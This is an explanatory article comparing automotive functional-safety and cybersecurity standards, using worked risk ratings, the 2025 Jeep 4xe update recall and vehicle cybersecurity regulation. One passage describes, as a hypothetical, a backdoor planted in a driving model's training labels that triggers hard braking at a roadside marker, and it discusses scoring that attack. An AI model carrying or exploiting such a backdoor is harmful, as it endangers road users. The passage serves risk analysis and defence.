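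*If it's not secure it's not safe*, by the consultancy Adelard, defines safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from its environment. A forged braking command involves both, because an attacker harms the car and the car then harms people. The standards partly reflect this overlap. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 added references to cybersecurity, and ISO/SAE 21434 relies on one part of ISO 26262.

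### Choosing the worst moment

*SaSeVAL* (2021) explains that ISO 26262 recommends rating a failure by its severity, how well the driver could control the car, and exposure. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. A random fault occurs independently of the driving situation, so low exposure makes harm less likely.

An attacker can time a failure for when it is most dangerous. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes an adversary who wants things to fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, work through an example from ISO/SAE 21434 in which a forged signal switches off a car's headlamps at night and the car hits a tree. If a car does 10% of its driving on unlit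 roads after dark, about 90% of random headlamp failures happen when the lamps matter much less. An attacker who knows the time and the car's position can cause every failure on an unlit road at night.

Accidental faults don't always occur at random moments. An error in the code for emergency manoeuvres appears only in emergencies, and a weak power supply is most likely to fail under heavy load. Safety engineers can allow for this by assuming that every failure happens in the worst surroundings. Attackers can choose when to act, but many know little about the situation on the road at that moment, since someone sending commands from another country may not see it. Their ability to choose the moment is a good reason not to rate an attack lower just because dangerous situations are rare, but it is a weak objection to an analysis that already assumed the worst situation.

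### What past frequency can predict

A chipmaker can estimate how often a chip will fail by counting failures in tests and in use. There is no such record for an attack that nobody has carried out, and once an attack has worked on one car, other attackers may copy it within days. ISO/SAE rate cybersecurity risk by how feasible an attack is and how much damage it would do, not by how often it has happened.

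Researchers had a similar dispute about terrorism. As Rios and Rios Insua recount, Ezell and colleagues defended conventional methods such as event trees, which multiply the probabilities of successive steps. Cox and Brown objected that these methods treat terrorists' decisions much like random events. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, add that attackers often know things analysts don't, so analysts can't produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on that knowledge. Similarly, a carmaker might rate an attack through its dealer website as improbable, unaware that a thief already has a dealer's password. An estimate can also become wrong once the carmaker acts on it, because protecting the entry points it considers most likely gives attackers a reason to try the others.

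But past frequency is a poor guide to many accidents too. Liu and colleagues note that ISO 26262 uses probabilities for random hardware failures, while systematic failures are usually hard to quantify. Software doesn't wear out, and a programming error may stay hidden for years until a particular combination of inputs occurs. The safety engineer Leveson (2019) cites the batteries of the Boeing 787, which were predicted to have one fault in 10 million flight hours but had two within two weeks.

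Some attacks, however, are fairly predictable. Many thieves act independently, so last year's thefts of a car model help predict this year's, at least until a new method spreads. Past frequency is least useful for predicting a first attack on a whole fleet, but it is also of little use for predicting the first serious error in a new program.

### Two channels with one shared flaw

Safety engineers often install two channels for a vital function so that one can take over if the other fails. In this invented example, a steering system has two channels and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The probability p that a given channel fails in a given hour is therefore 10⁻⁵. If the failures are independent,

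P(both fail in the same hour) = p² = 10⁻¹⁰

or once in 10 billion hours. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would have one double failure about every 25 years. This assumes that the car detects the first failure and the driver stops within the hour. If a failed channel could go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, double failures would be about 1,000 times as frequent.

Now let both channels run the same software, with one flaw that an attacker can use to disable them together. If q is the probability that someone attacks a given car in a given hour,

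P(both fail in the same hour) ≈ q + p²

The second channel still protects against worn-out parts, but it doesn't change q. The table uses an invented q of one in a million. It also includes a case with no attacker, in which 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both.

| Case | Double failure in one car | Fleet of a million cars |
|---|---|---|
| Independent channels | Once in 10 billion hours | One every 25 years |
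| 1% of failures have a shared cause | Once in 10 million hours | 40 a year |
| Shared flaw, attacks on single cars | Once in a million hours | 400 a year |
| Shared flaw, one attack on every car | No meaningful average | About 46,000 moving cars at the same time |

The last figure is the average number of cars on the road at any moment, since 400 hours is about 4.6% of a year. An attacker who waited for rush hour would reach more of them.

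The second row shows that independence can fail without an attacker, which safety engineers have long known. ISO defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements because of a single event or root cause. A manufacturer can lower the safety requirements on each of two redundant parts only if the parts are sufficiently independent, so engineers look for shared power supplies, software and anything else that could disable both. A shared security flaw belongs on that list and affects the calculation in the same way.

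The difference is in how engineers can reduce the risk. They can estimate the 1% from earlier failures, but they have no comparable basis for estimating q. They can also give the two channels different software, which helps against both errors and attacks but protects less against attacks. In the example, a second, independent channel makes accidental failure 100,000 times less likely. But if a patient attacker needs three months to find a flaw in each program, the second channel only doubles the work to about six months, after which the attacker can use both flaws together.

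Attacks and hardware failures can also make each other more likely. An attack can cause a part to malfunction, and a malfunction can disable a security check. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, describe this with a copula, a function that combines two separate probabilities into a joint one:

H(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

Here F₁ is the probability of a hardware failure by time x₁, F₂ is the probability of a successful attack by time x₂, and C represents how strongly the two are linked. If the separate probabilities are 1% and 2%, the joint probability is 0.02% when the events are independent and 1% when the link is as strong as possible, meaning every hardware failure coincides with a successful attack.

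Li and colleagues prove that the joint probability rises with the strength of the link and that prompt security patches lower this probability. But their experiments are simulations, and the modeler has to choose the strength of the link. The model can therefore show how the risks would combine at a given strength, but it can't show how closely they are linked in real cars.

### Rising risk in an unchanged car

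A car can become less secure without any change to its hardware or software. Someone may discover a flaw that was there from the start, or publish a tool that makes a difficult attack easy. The ISO/SAE standard lists an outdated cryptographic algorithm as an example of a weakness. An algorithm that was hard to break when the car was new may be easy to break ten years later. The standard therefore includes continual monitoring and vulnerability management until the manufacturer ends cybersecurity support.

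Li and colleagues represent one form of this rising risk as

λ(t) = αt^β

where λ is the number of attack attempts per unit of time, t is the time elapsed, α sets the overall level and β sets how fast the attempts increase. If β is 2, the rate quadruples whenever t doubles. The formula is an assumption about a determined attacker, and a real campaign might stop once the attacker loses interest.

Hardware becomes more likely to fail with age because the part itself changes. But safety risk can also rise when only the car's surroundings change, for example if a city fills with a new kind of electric scooter that the car's detector doesn't recognize. ISO 21448 covers such changes by including measures for the period when the car is in use.

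Security risks and functional safety hazards differ more clearly in how publicity affects them. Announcing that a brake hose may crack doesn't make any hose more likely to crack, and owners can drive to a workshop. Publishing a working attack, however, lets more people carry it out. A carmaker therefore has good reason to announce a brake defect at once, but may have to prepare a repair before it gives details of a security flaw.

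### Safe stops provoked on purpose

Many safety systems switch to a safe state when they detect a possible fault. ISO gives the example of two temperature sensors. If their readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats the difference as a fault and enters a safe state. An attacker who falsifies one reading can therefore shut the system down when nothing is wrong. If the attacker falsifies both readings by the same amount, the comparison detects nothing, just as ISO describes for a common mode failure.

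A car's safe state may be to stop. The mirror attack on Autoware made a car stop for an obstacle that did not exist. If random sensor faults stopped each car once in 20 years, most owners would accept that for the sake of caution. But an attacker beside a narrow bridge could stop every car that tries to cross it, so stopping may be the right response to rare faults and the wrong one when someone can trigger it at will.

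Safety engineers can answer that their own analysis already treats an unnecessary stop as a hazard. Hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision whether a mirror or dirt on a sensor triggered it. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 also added guidance on fault tolerance, a system's ability to keep working after a fault. The usual remedies, such as adding a third sensor or slowing down gradually, help in both cases.

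This objection counters most of the premise, but an analysis of random faults could still miss attacks that target the fallback itself. If a car returns control to the driver whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker could make them disagree just before a sharp bend.

### Theft, tracking and extortion

ISO 26262 covers injuries caused by malfunctions. ISO/SAE 21434 also covers other kinds of harm, which Marques and colleagues list as financial, operational and privacy harm alongside safety. A thief may unlock a car, a stalker may track its location and a blackmailer may disable it until someone pays, all without affecting its brakes or steering.

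This difference arguably comes from the definitions rather than the risks. Some safety engineers define safety as freedom from any loss that matters to the people concerned, including lost property or a damaged reputation. Under that definition, theft is a safety problem too. Ordinary faults can also cause financial and privacy harm. The Volkswagen Group data exposure began with a mistake, and a car that won't start costs its owner money.

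A different definition would remove the boundary, but a carmaker that keeps the narrower one needs a separate analysis for theft and tracking, or nobody will look for them. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't cover every loss either. It defines a damage scenario as an adverse consequence that affects a road user, a term that includes the vehicle's owner. If an owner unlocks heated seats without paying, only the manufacturer loses money, so the loss alone doesn't meet the definition.

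### Loss of control as a common framework

The most general objection to this argument comes from systems theory. Older safety methods trace an accident through a chain of failed parts. Leveson argues that the assumptions behind these methods no longer hold for highly connected systems that depend on software, and proposes systems theory as a basis for both safety and security. On this view, an accident happens when a system fails to keep its behaviour within safe limits, whether the cause is a failed part, an attack or something else.

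Liu and colleagues list a method based on this idea, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), among the tools for safety analysis, and a variant called STPA-Sec among those for security. Applied to a hybrid car, it might proceed as follows:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury.
2. They identify a dangerous state that could lead to one, such as a sudden loss of drive power in moving traffic.
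3. They map which computers send which commands, and look for actions that would produce that state. One is a restart of the computer that controls the hybrid drive while the car is moving.
4. They list possible causes of the restart, including a programming error, a missing message and a message forged by an attacker.

Engineers consider attackers only at the fourth step of the analysis. A rule against restarting the drive computer while the car is moving would help against all three causes, and engineers can write it without knowing which cause is most likely.

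The method's weakness is that an attacker may be able to remove the rule. A programming error elsewhere in the car wouldn't normally change the software that enforces the rule, but an attacker who controls an update server might. Analysts therefore have to ask who could change each protection, which is more work than adding a few causes at the end of the analysis.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) combines the two fields less completely. Its workflow for the perception software of automated cars starts from one description of the system, identifies safety hazards and security threats in parallel, and ends with separate safety and security goals that engineers can compare. Li and colleagues criticize most combined methods for placing the two analyses next to each other without modelling how an attack leads to a malfunction or the reverse. That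 criticism may apply here too, although the shared description makes safety and security teams more likely to notice such links.

### The Jeep update of October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to the infotainment system of its 4xe plug-in hybrids. Owners of the Wrangler 4xe soon reported suddenly losing power while driving, and some cars stopped working altogether, according to Cars.com's *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*.

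The manufacturer, FCA US, reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) that after the update, communication between the telematics unit and the computer that controls the hybrid drive could be incomplete, and the drive computer could then restart. If that happened on the road, the car could lose drive power without warning. The recall covered 24,238 Wranglers from the 2023 to 2025 model years.

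FCA US opened its investigation on 14 October, the day NHTSA phoned to report more than 200 complaints. By the next day, the company had 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the fault, and knew of no accidents or injuries. It had estimated that all the recalled cars had the defect, so the small number of reports suggests that the fault did not stop every car. FCA US prevented further power losses by changing a setting on its back end. On 23 October it still had no final remedy, and dealers could not sell the affected cars, according to FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025).

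Nobody attacked these cars, so under ISO 26262 the fault in the update was a systematic failure. But it had several features that are supposed to distinguish attacks. One cause affected thousands of cars within days, and years of reliable driving gave no warning of it. A signature check would not have blocked the update, because it came from the manufacturer. Sending the update to a few hundred cars first might have exposed the fault, and the same precaution would limit the damage from a malicious update.

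An attacker who controlled the telematics unit might also be able to cause the same restart by deliberately interrupting the unit's communication. The recall documents don't say whether this was possible, but a drive computer that keeps working when the telematics unit stops communicating would be protected against both the fault and the attack. The main difference is that an attacker, unlike the programming error, could have responded to FCA US's change of setting by looking for another way to cause a restart. An attacker could also have waited for a holiday weekend to start.

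Liotou and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 was written for vehicles whose functions were fixed at production, and that it has no binding process for re-certifying safety claims after a later update. They describe strict isolation of programs as one safeguard, although it reduces the flexibility that carmakers want from software. Isolation alone would probably not have been enough in the Jeep case, because the problem arose in communication between two computers.

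### A confusing sign that nobody planted

If an advertisement beside a motorway includes a realistic picture of a 30 km/h sign, a car's camera system might read it as a real limit and cause the car to slow sharply in fast traffic. This case falls under ISO 21448 because no part has malfunctioned and nobody meant any harm.

In that standard, ISO asks manufacturers to identify "triggering conditions", the circumstances that expose a weakness in a function. It also divides driving situations into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Once engineers know about the advertisement, they can test similar pictures and have the software compare an unexpected limit with the map.

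If a prankster puts up a picture to make cars brake, the event is a cybersecurity threat, which ISO 21448 excludes. The camera image, the braking and the useful remedies are the same as they would be if the picture had been put up without that intent. A crash investigator with only the car's data could not tell which standard applied.

Road testing predicts the danger from misleading pictures better when they occur by chance than when an attacker places them. If they occur by chance once in 5 million kilometres, a carmaker may reasonably judge the remaining risk acceptable, but an attacker can put one on every approach to a city. An attacker can also search by computer for patterns that are very unlikely to occur naturally, which no amount of ordinary driving would test well. ISO 21448 covers the weakness that both cases share, but evidence that this weakness rarely causes trouble by chance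 doesn't apply to deliberate attacks.

### A server outage that strands cars

In another hypothetical case, a car-sharing company's cars ask a server for permission before they unlock or start. An expired certificate stops the server for six hours, and hundreds of customers can't use the cars. The cars are working as designed, so ISO 26262 doesn't obviously apply. ISO 21448 covers communication with a "back office" if it can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a safety hazard. Being unable to restart a car on a level crossing would meet that condition, but being stuck outside a supermarket probably would not.

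ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't cover the outage either, because there was no attacker, so most of the stranded customers' cases may fall outside all three standards. If criminals had stopped the server to demand a ransom, the customers would still have been stranded. The server would still be outside the scope of ISO/SAE 21434, although the car's threat analysis could include its dependence on the server. Because the standards divide the work by cause and by type of equipment, a failure in a connected service can be outside the scope of all of them even when the effect on the driver is the same.

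The company could let a car run without the server for a day after its last successful check. This would help in an accidental outage and make an attack on the server less effective. But a customer whose booking has ended could then block the car's mobile connection and keep driving. Menon and Vidalis classify such conflicts between safety and security and suggest resolving them with several layers of defence. Here, the company could allow a car to restart offline during a trip but require a connection to start a new trip.

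## Rating the same event as a safety hazard and as a security risk

The same event can get the highest rating as a safety hazard under ISO 26262 and a low rating as a security risk under ISO/SAE 21434, because the two procedures measure different things. In this hypothetical example, a car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway brakes hard for no reason, and the car behind runs into it. The ratings are illustrative, and engineers who knew the car's design might choose differently.

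### The braking as a safety hazard

In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers rate a malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales. The definitions here come from Part 3 of ISO 26262.

1. Severity runs from S0 to S3 and describes how badly people could be hurt. The choice here is S3, which includes fatal injuries. As a rough guide, a simple rule that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, used for comparison assigns S3 when two vehicles' speeds differ by 30 km/h or more.
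2. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how common the driving situation is. The choice is E4, for situations that make up more than 10% of average driving time.
3. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and describes how well people could avoid the harm. The choice is C3, which means that fewer than 90% of drivers or other road users could do so. The driver behind has very little time to react.

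The engineers then look up the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) in the standard's table. This is the part for S3:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | **D** |

Level A is the least demanding and D the most. QM means ordinary quality management is enough. The unintended braking gets ASIL D, so developers must follow the strictest requirements for design and testing.

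A different judgement about the driver behind would change the result. If 95% of drivers could avoid the collision, controllability would be C2 and the level would fall to ASIL C. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a car slowing from 40 km/h malfunctions 33 metres from someone crossing the road. Safety engineers rated controllability C1, giving ASIL B, because the driver had room to react. A language model rated it C3, giving ASIL D.

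Trained engineers can be fairly consistent. In the 3,000 industrial cases that Wu and colleagues collected, two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. But every case involved the same malfunction, unintended drive force, and the reviewers had first practised on shared examples.

### The braking as a security risk

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). In a TARA, an asset is something worth protecting, and a damage scenario is the harm to a road user. A threat scenario is a possible cause of that harm, and an attack path is the series of actions that carries out the threat scenario. Two attack paths could lead to the same braking event.

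| Step | Remote compromise | False LiDAR obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The brake request on the car's internal network | The LiDAR data that the car uses to detect obstacles |
| Damage scenario | Hard braking on a motorway causes a rear-end collision | The same |
| Threat scenario | An attacker forges the brake request | An attacker makes the LiDAR record a vehicle that isn't there |
| Attack path | Take over the telematics unit, get past the gateway and send the request | Set up mirrors beside the road |

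Analysts rate the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The injury criteria come from ISO 26262, as Marques and colleagues explain, so S3 becomes "severe" for both paths. The analysts then rate how feasible each attack is, instead of rating exposure and controllability.

The standard doesn't prescribe a method for rating feasibility, but its Annex G gives three example methods. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the values for the most detailed one, which adds up points for the effort an attacker needs.

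| Factor | Example values in Annex G |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

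A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

For the first attacker to attempt the remote compromise, the illustrative ratings are more than six months of work (19), several experts (8), public knowledge (0), an unlimited window of opportunity (0) and specialized equipment (4). The total of 31 corresponds to very low feasibility. The Nissan Leaf researchers took more than a year and learned what they needed from parts and equipment they could buy.

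For the LiDAR path, the choices are up to a month (4), one expert (6), public knowledge (0), a difficult window (10) and standard equipment (0). They total 20, which means low feasibility. The window is difficult because the attacker needs the right spot beside a motorway and each car passes within seconds. These choices are less certain than those for the remote path because the published mirror attack stopped a research car at 8 km/h, and no one has shown that it works at motorway speed. Breier and Hou also caution that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility.

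The example matrix in Annex H combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remote compromise gets a risk value of 2 and the false obstacle gets 3. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. A company with that threshold would take no action against the remote compromise, even though the same braking is rated ASIL D when it results from an accidental malfunction.

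The two results are compatible because an ASIL sets how rigorously engineers must work, while a risk value helps them decide whether a risk needs treatment. ISO/SAE 21434 also has cybersecurity assurance levels, from 1 to 4, which are closer to ASILs.

### A published exploit and faster tools

A published exploit saves later attackers most of the work, and AI tools can reduce that work even when no exploit has been published. The table gives new ratings for both paths under each of these changes separately. The points are in the same order as the factors above.

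| | First attacker | Someone has published a working exploit | AI tools, no published exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote compromise, points | 19 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 31 | 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 14 |
| Feasibility and risk value | Very low, 2 | High, 5 | Medium, 4 |
| False LiDAR obstacle, points | 4 + 6 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 20 | 1 + 3 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 14 | 4 + 3 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 17 |
| Feasibility and risk value | Low, 3 | Medium, 4 | Medium, 4 |

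Publication makes the remote compromise the greater risk. A follower, someone copying the published attack, still needs a place beside the motorway to use the mirrors but can use the remote exploit from anywhere. In their paper on attacks on car hardware, Breier and Hou recommend rating such attacks from the start as if a follower were carrying them out, if a method has been published or nobody has shown that the hardware resists it. Cars can stay in use for well over a decade, so followers have plenty of time. However, an update could block the remote attack within weeks, while the mirrors would keep working until the carmaker changed how the car responds to a single sensor.

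The AI column is based on the assumption that AI tools let one expert do in a month what previously took several experts more than half a year. Evidence that AI models find software flaws quickly makes a large reduction in effort plausible, but it doesn't establish this figure. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) reports that American agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI to develop tools against industrial controllers. The warning did not concern cars. AI could help calculate the mirror angles for the false obstacle, but someone would still have to test them at the roadside.

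The result also depends heavily on the boundaries between time categories. If the AI-assisted attack took six weeks instead of a month, its time score would be 17 instead of 4. The total would rise from 14 to 27, and the risk value would fall from 4 to 2. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) uses a different scale, which gives 10 points for up to six months. With that score, the total would be 20 and the risk value 3.

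### Why two analysts can get different answers

Breier and Hou show how far feasibility ratings can diverge for a single attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to defeat a control unit's check on its software. The attack totals 27 (very low feasibility) for the first attacker, 21 (low) for a stranger who would have to remove and replace the unit unnoticed, 15 (medium) for a later attacker in a workshop, and 11 (high) for a later attacker who owns the car. These ratings are for the same hardware and differ only in their assumptions about the attacker. Breier and Hou also cite industry researchers who found that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

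The choice of method can affect the rating as much as the choice of numbers. Another example in Annex G uses only where the attacker has to be, and rates network attacks as high, attacks from nearby ("adjacent") as medium, local attacks as low and physical attacks as very low. Under this method, the remote compromise would get a risk value of 5 before anyone had found a flaw. The false obstacle would get 4 if the analyst considered a roadside mirror adjacent and 2 if the analyst considered it physical.

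The third example uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on where the attacker has to be, C on the attack's complexity, P on the access rights it requires and U on whether a user has to do something. For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E can't exceed 0.91. Any score up to 1.05 means very low feasibility. Extracting a key shared by a whole fleet through an open debugging port therefore gets the same feasibility rating as extracting a key from a well-tested security chip.

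Even the standard's worked example can receive a different risk value. In the headlamp case from the previous section, a forged signal has severe impact and medium feasibility, which gives a risk value of 4. Marques and colleagues derived their ratings from a public catalogue of attack patterns and got 3. They suggest that their value may be more realistic because it reflects the particular Bluetooth attack, but there is no test to determine which value is correct.

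### What the risk value leaves out

Feasibility scores measure effort, not probability. An attack rated at 8 points of effort may never happen if nobody has a reason to carry it out. A risk value of 4 doesn't mean twice the danger of a 2, so a carmaker can't multiply risk values by the number of cars to predict crashes. A risk value of 5 has no probability attached to it. An ASIL is not a probability either, but ISO 26262 suggests a target for ASIL D of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

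The five factors also don't include how many cars an attack can reach. The published remote exploit would get the same 5 whether it worked on one car or a million. The standard allows carmakers to address this by adding their own impact categories. Breier and Hou instead ask for stronger evidence when an attack on one unit could help an attacker reach others. In those cases, if the impact is major or severe, the carmaker needs test results it can review, not just a supplier's summary. This doesn't change the risk value directly, but engineers can't assume the hardware resists attack until they have the evidence.

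Training data poisoning is especially hard to score. Suppose an employee of a labelling supplier plants a backdoor that makes the car brake hard when it detects a certain roadside marker. Illustrative ratings for this attack are up to a month (4), one expert (6), confidential knowledge (7), an easy window of opportunity (1) and standard equipment (0). These total 18, which means medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. An outsider with a difficult window would score 27, for a risk value of 2.

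Neither score covers the whole attack. After the carmaker installs the poisoned model in its cars, anyone who learns about the marker can use it. That person's attack might score points only for a difficult window of opportunity, for a total of 10 and a risk value of 5. The points also don't measure what share of the data the attacker must alter or how often the backdoor would work after training. Breier and Hou cite research on driving models that concluded a single value can't express the attacker's effort. ISO/SAE 21434 also doesn't cover the back-end servers that hold the training set.

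### Automated threat analysis

A TARA may include hundreds of threat scenarios, and analysts usually work through them by hand. Medam and Quinelato cite interviews in which 15 practitioners called the work labour-intensive and the available threat catalogues unsatisfactory.

*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a system that divides threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) among language models. An engineer enters a threat scenario and a description of the car's parts, software versions and connections. One model proposes attack steps for each part, another joins the steps into complete paths and checks that they fit together, and a third rates feasibility and impact. For a series of steps, the system uses the highest score that any step received on each factor, so a long path gets the same score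 as a short one with equally hard steps.

The researchers tested the system on components from four cars, and penetration testers confirmed 11 of its attack paths. In two of the cars, the route from the infotainment system through the gateway to the door controls looked the same on a diagram. But the cars had different software versions and debugging connections, so the best attacks differed, and the risk value was 3 for one car and 4 for the other. A fixed catalogue of threats could easily have missed this difference.

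Yang and colleagues also asked seven security specialists to compare the system's attack trees (diagrams of attack paths) with trees drawn by human experts. On average, the system's trees scored 105% higher for novelty, 44% higher for how well they matched the actual components, and only about 6% higher for logic. They were also slightly more repetitive. The system took 0.43 minutes per case, 98.8% less than the experts, which implies that the experts needed about 36 minutes. Two companies, Xiaomi and the supplier UAES, have used it to generate more than 8,200 trees. The confirmed paths are good evidence that the system can find real attacks, but they don't show how many it misses.

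In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could reconstruct four published attacks, including those on the Jeep and the Leaf. They removed each attack from the models' reference material and hid the car's name. Across 320 runs with eight models, commercial models averaged 59 out of 100 and openly available models averaged 39. The models usually identified how an attacker would get in (95%) and what the attacker could do to the car (99%), but they correctly reconstructed how the attacker would run code on the target in only 15% of cases. An analyst needs the details of that step to judge feasibility, so Pi and colleagues leave that judgement to human experts.

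The scores may be too favourable. Removing all the reference material changed them by less than 1.2 points, so the models may have reproduced attacks from their training data instead of deriving them. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was also one of the eight models tested, and it ranked first.

Language models have also had trouble with safety ratings. Wu and colleagues gave nine models the driving situations from their industrial cases. The models usually identified who was at risk, but the best score for choosing the ASIL was 0.261 out of 1, averaged so that rare levels count as much as common ones. When asked to write out their reasoning, the models wrongly rated 41.0% of ASIL A to C cases as QM, up from 14.9%. A carmaker that relied on such a rating would apply no special safety requirements to a hazard that needs them.

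Stronger models have since replaced those in all three tests, so current systems may do better. For now, the tests provide more support for using language models to suggest attack paths than for letting them set the final ratings.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Suppose the car brakes because an AI model mistakes a shadow for a vehicle, with no attacker involved. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives guidance for such models. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems and also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a model that optimizes engine performance.

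Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, so engineers would still get the ASIL D rating for the braking from ISO 26262. They would then use ISO/PAS 8800 to set requirements for the AI model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what those requirements should be based on, including the conditions the model will operate in, the safety requirements assigned to it and any weaknesses found during use. For the braking example, engineers might limit how often the model reports a vehicle on an empty road, and require test recordings with low sun and long shadows.

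*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses a program that estimates a battery's remaining charge to show which standard applies to which part of a system. The AI model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while ISO 26262 still applies to other parts. A system with complex sensors, such as the LiDAR in the braking example, would also need ISO 21448.

Under the specification, engineers also analyse how gaps in a training dataset could cause harm, set requirements for the data, verify that it meets them and update it while the cars are in use. Abbaspour and colleagues propose turning these requirements into measurable targets that engineers can trace back to a safety goal. Such checks might expose some poisoned data, but ISO describes the specification's subject as errors and inadequate outputs, not deliberate attacks, so a carmaker still needs a separate security analysis of its training data.

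*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into error limits for the AI component. According to the paper, they haven't done this for cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary.

It is hard to prove that a model meets such a limit. If a carmaker set a hypothetical target of one false hard braking in 100 million hours, it would need about 300 million hours of driving without one to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher. A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year would take nine months to cover that, and a new version of the model could behave differently. Engineers therefore have to combine road data with simulation, tests of individual parts and a second sensor that can overrule the model.

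ISO plans to revise the specification. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists the first part of the new series, on vocabulary, as registered on 7 October 2026. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a related project that began in June, may help carmakers decide what to measure.

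## What the law requires and whom it treats as the attacker

ISO's standards are voluntary, but in many countries a carmaker can't sell a car without meeting legal requirements for cybersecurity. Most of these laws assume that the attacker is an outsider and make the manufacturer responsible for defending the car. The United States has also restricted connected-car technology from China and Russia. It is concerned that a manufacturer, a supplier or their government could attack a car through access the car is designed to give them.

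### How a car gets security approval

UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) works through type approval, in which a government authority approves a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) counts 58 parties, mostly countries, that apply the regulation. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, is not one of them.

The process has four steps, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025):

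1. The authority assesses the manufacturer's cyber security management system, meaning its processes for finding and treating risks from development until the last vehicle of a type leaves the road. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years.
2. The manufacturer assesses the risks to the particular type, including those from suppliers and outside systems, and protects the vehicle against them. R155 doesn't prescribe a scoring method, and carmakers widely use ISO/SAE 21434.
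3. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated high.
4. The manufacturer keeps watching for attacks and new flaws after the sale, partly through data from customers' vehicles, and reports to the authority at least once a year. If the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, which can also cost the manufacturer its type approvals.

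R155 requires manufacturers to deal with serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe" but doesn't specify a number of days, so it is hard to say whether a delay like the one in the PerfektBlue repairs would break the rule.

China's mandatory standard GB 44495 (2024) also requires a management system, but it is more specific because it adds technical requirements and test methods. For example, a car's externally connected systems may not contain a serious flaw that the manufacturer has not dealt with more than six months after an authoritative industry database published it. A fixed time limit is easier to enforce, though this one applies only to published flaws.

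UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) covers software updates, including those that a workshop installs by cable, as the software company itemis points out. The manufacturer gives each approved software configuration an identification number and checks before every update whether the change affects the approval. If an update fails or stops halfway, the manufacturer must be able to restore the earlier state, according to the testing company UL. This only partly fills the gap that ISO 26262 leaves for updates after the sale, because an update that installs correctly can still cause a fault on the road.

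| Rule | Applies from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| R155 in the EU | 6 July 2022 for new types, 7 July 2024 for all new registrations | Older types registered before July 2024, and farm vehicles |
| R155 in Great Britain | 1 June 2026 for new types | Types already on sale, and motorcycles |
| R156 in the EU | The same dates as R155 | Vehicles whose software can't be updated |
| GB 44495 in China | 1 January 2026 for new types, 1 January 2028 for existing types | Vehicles sold before those dates, and motorcycles |

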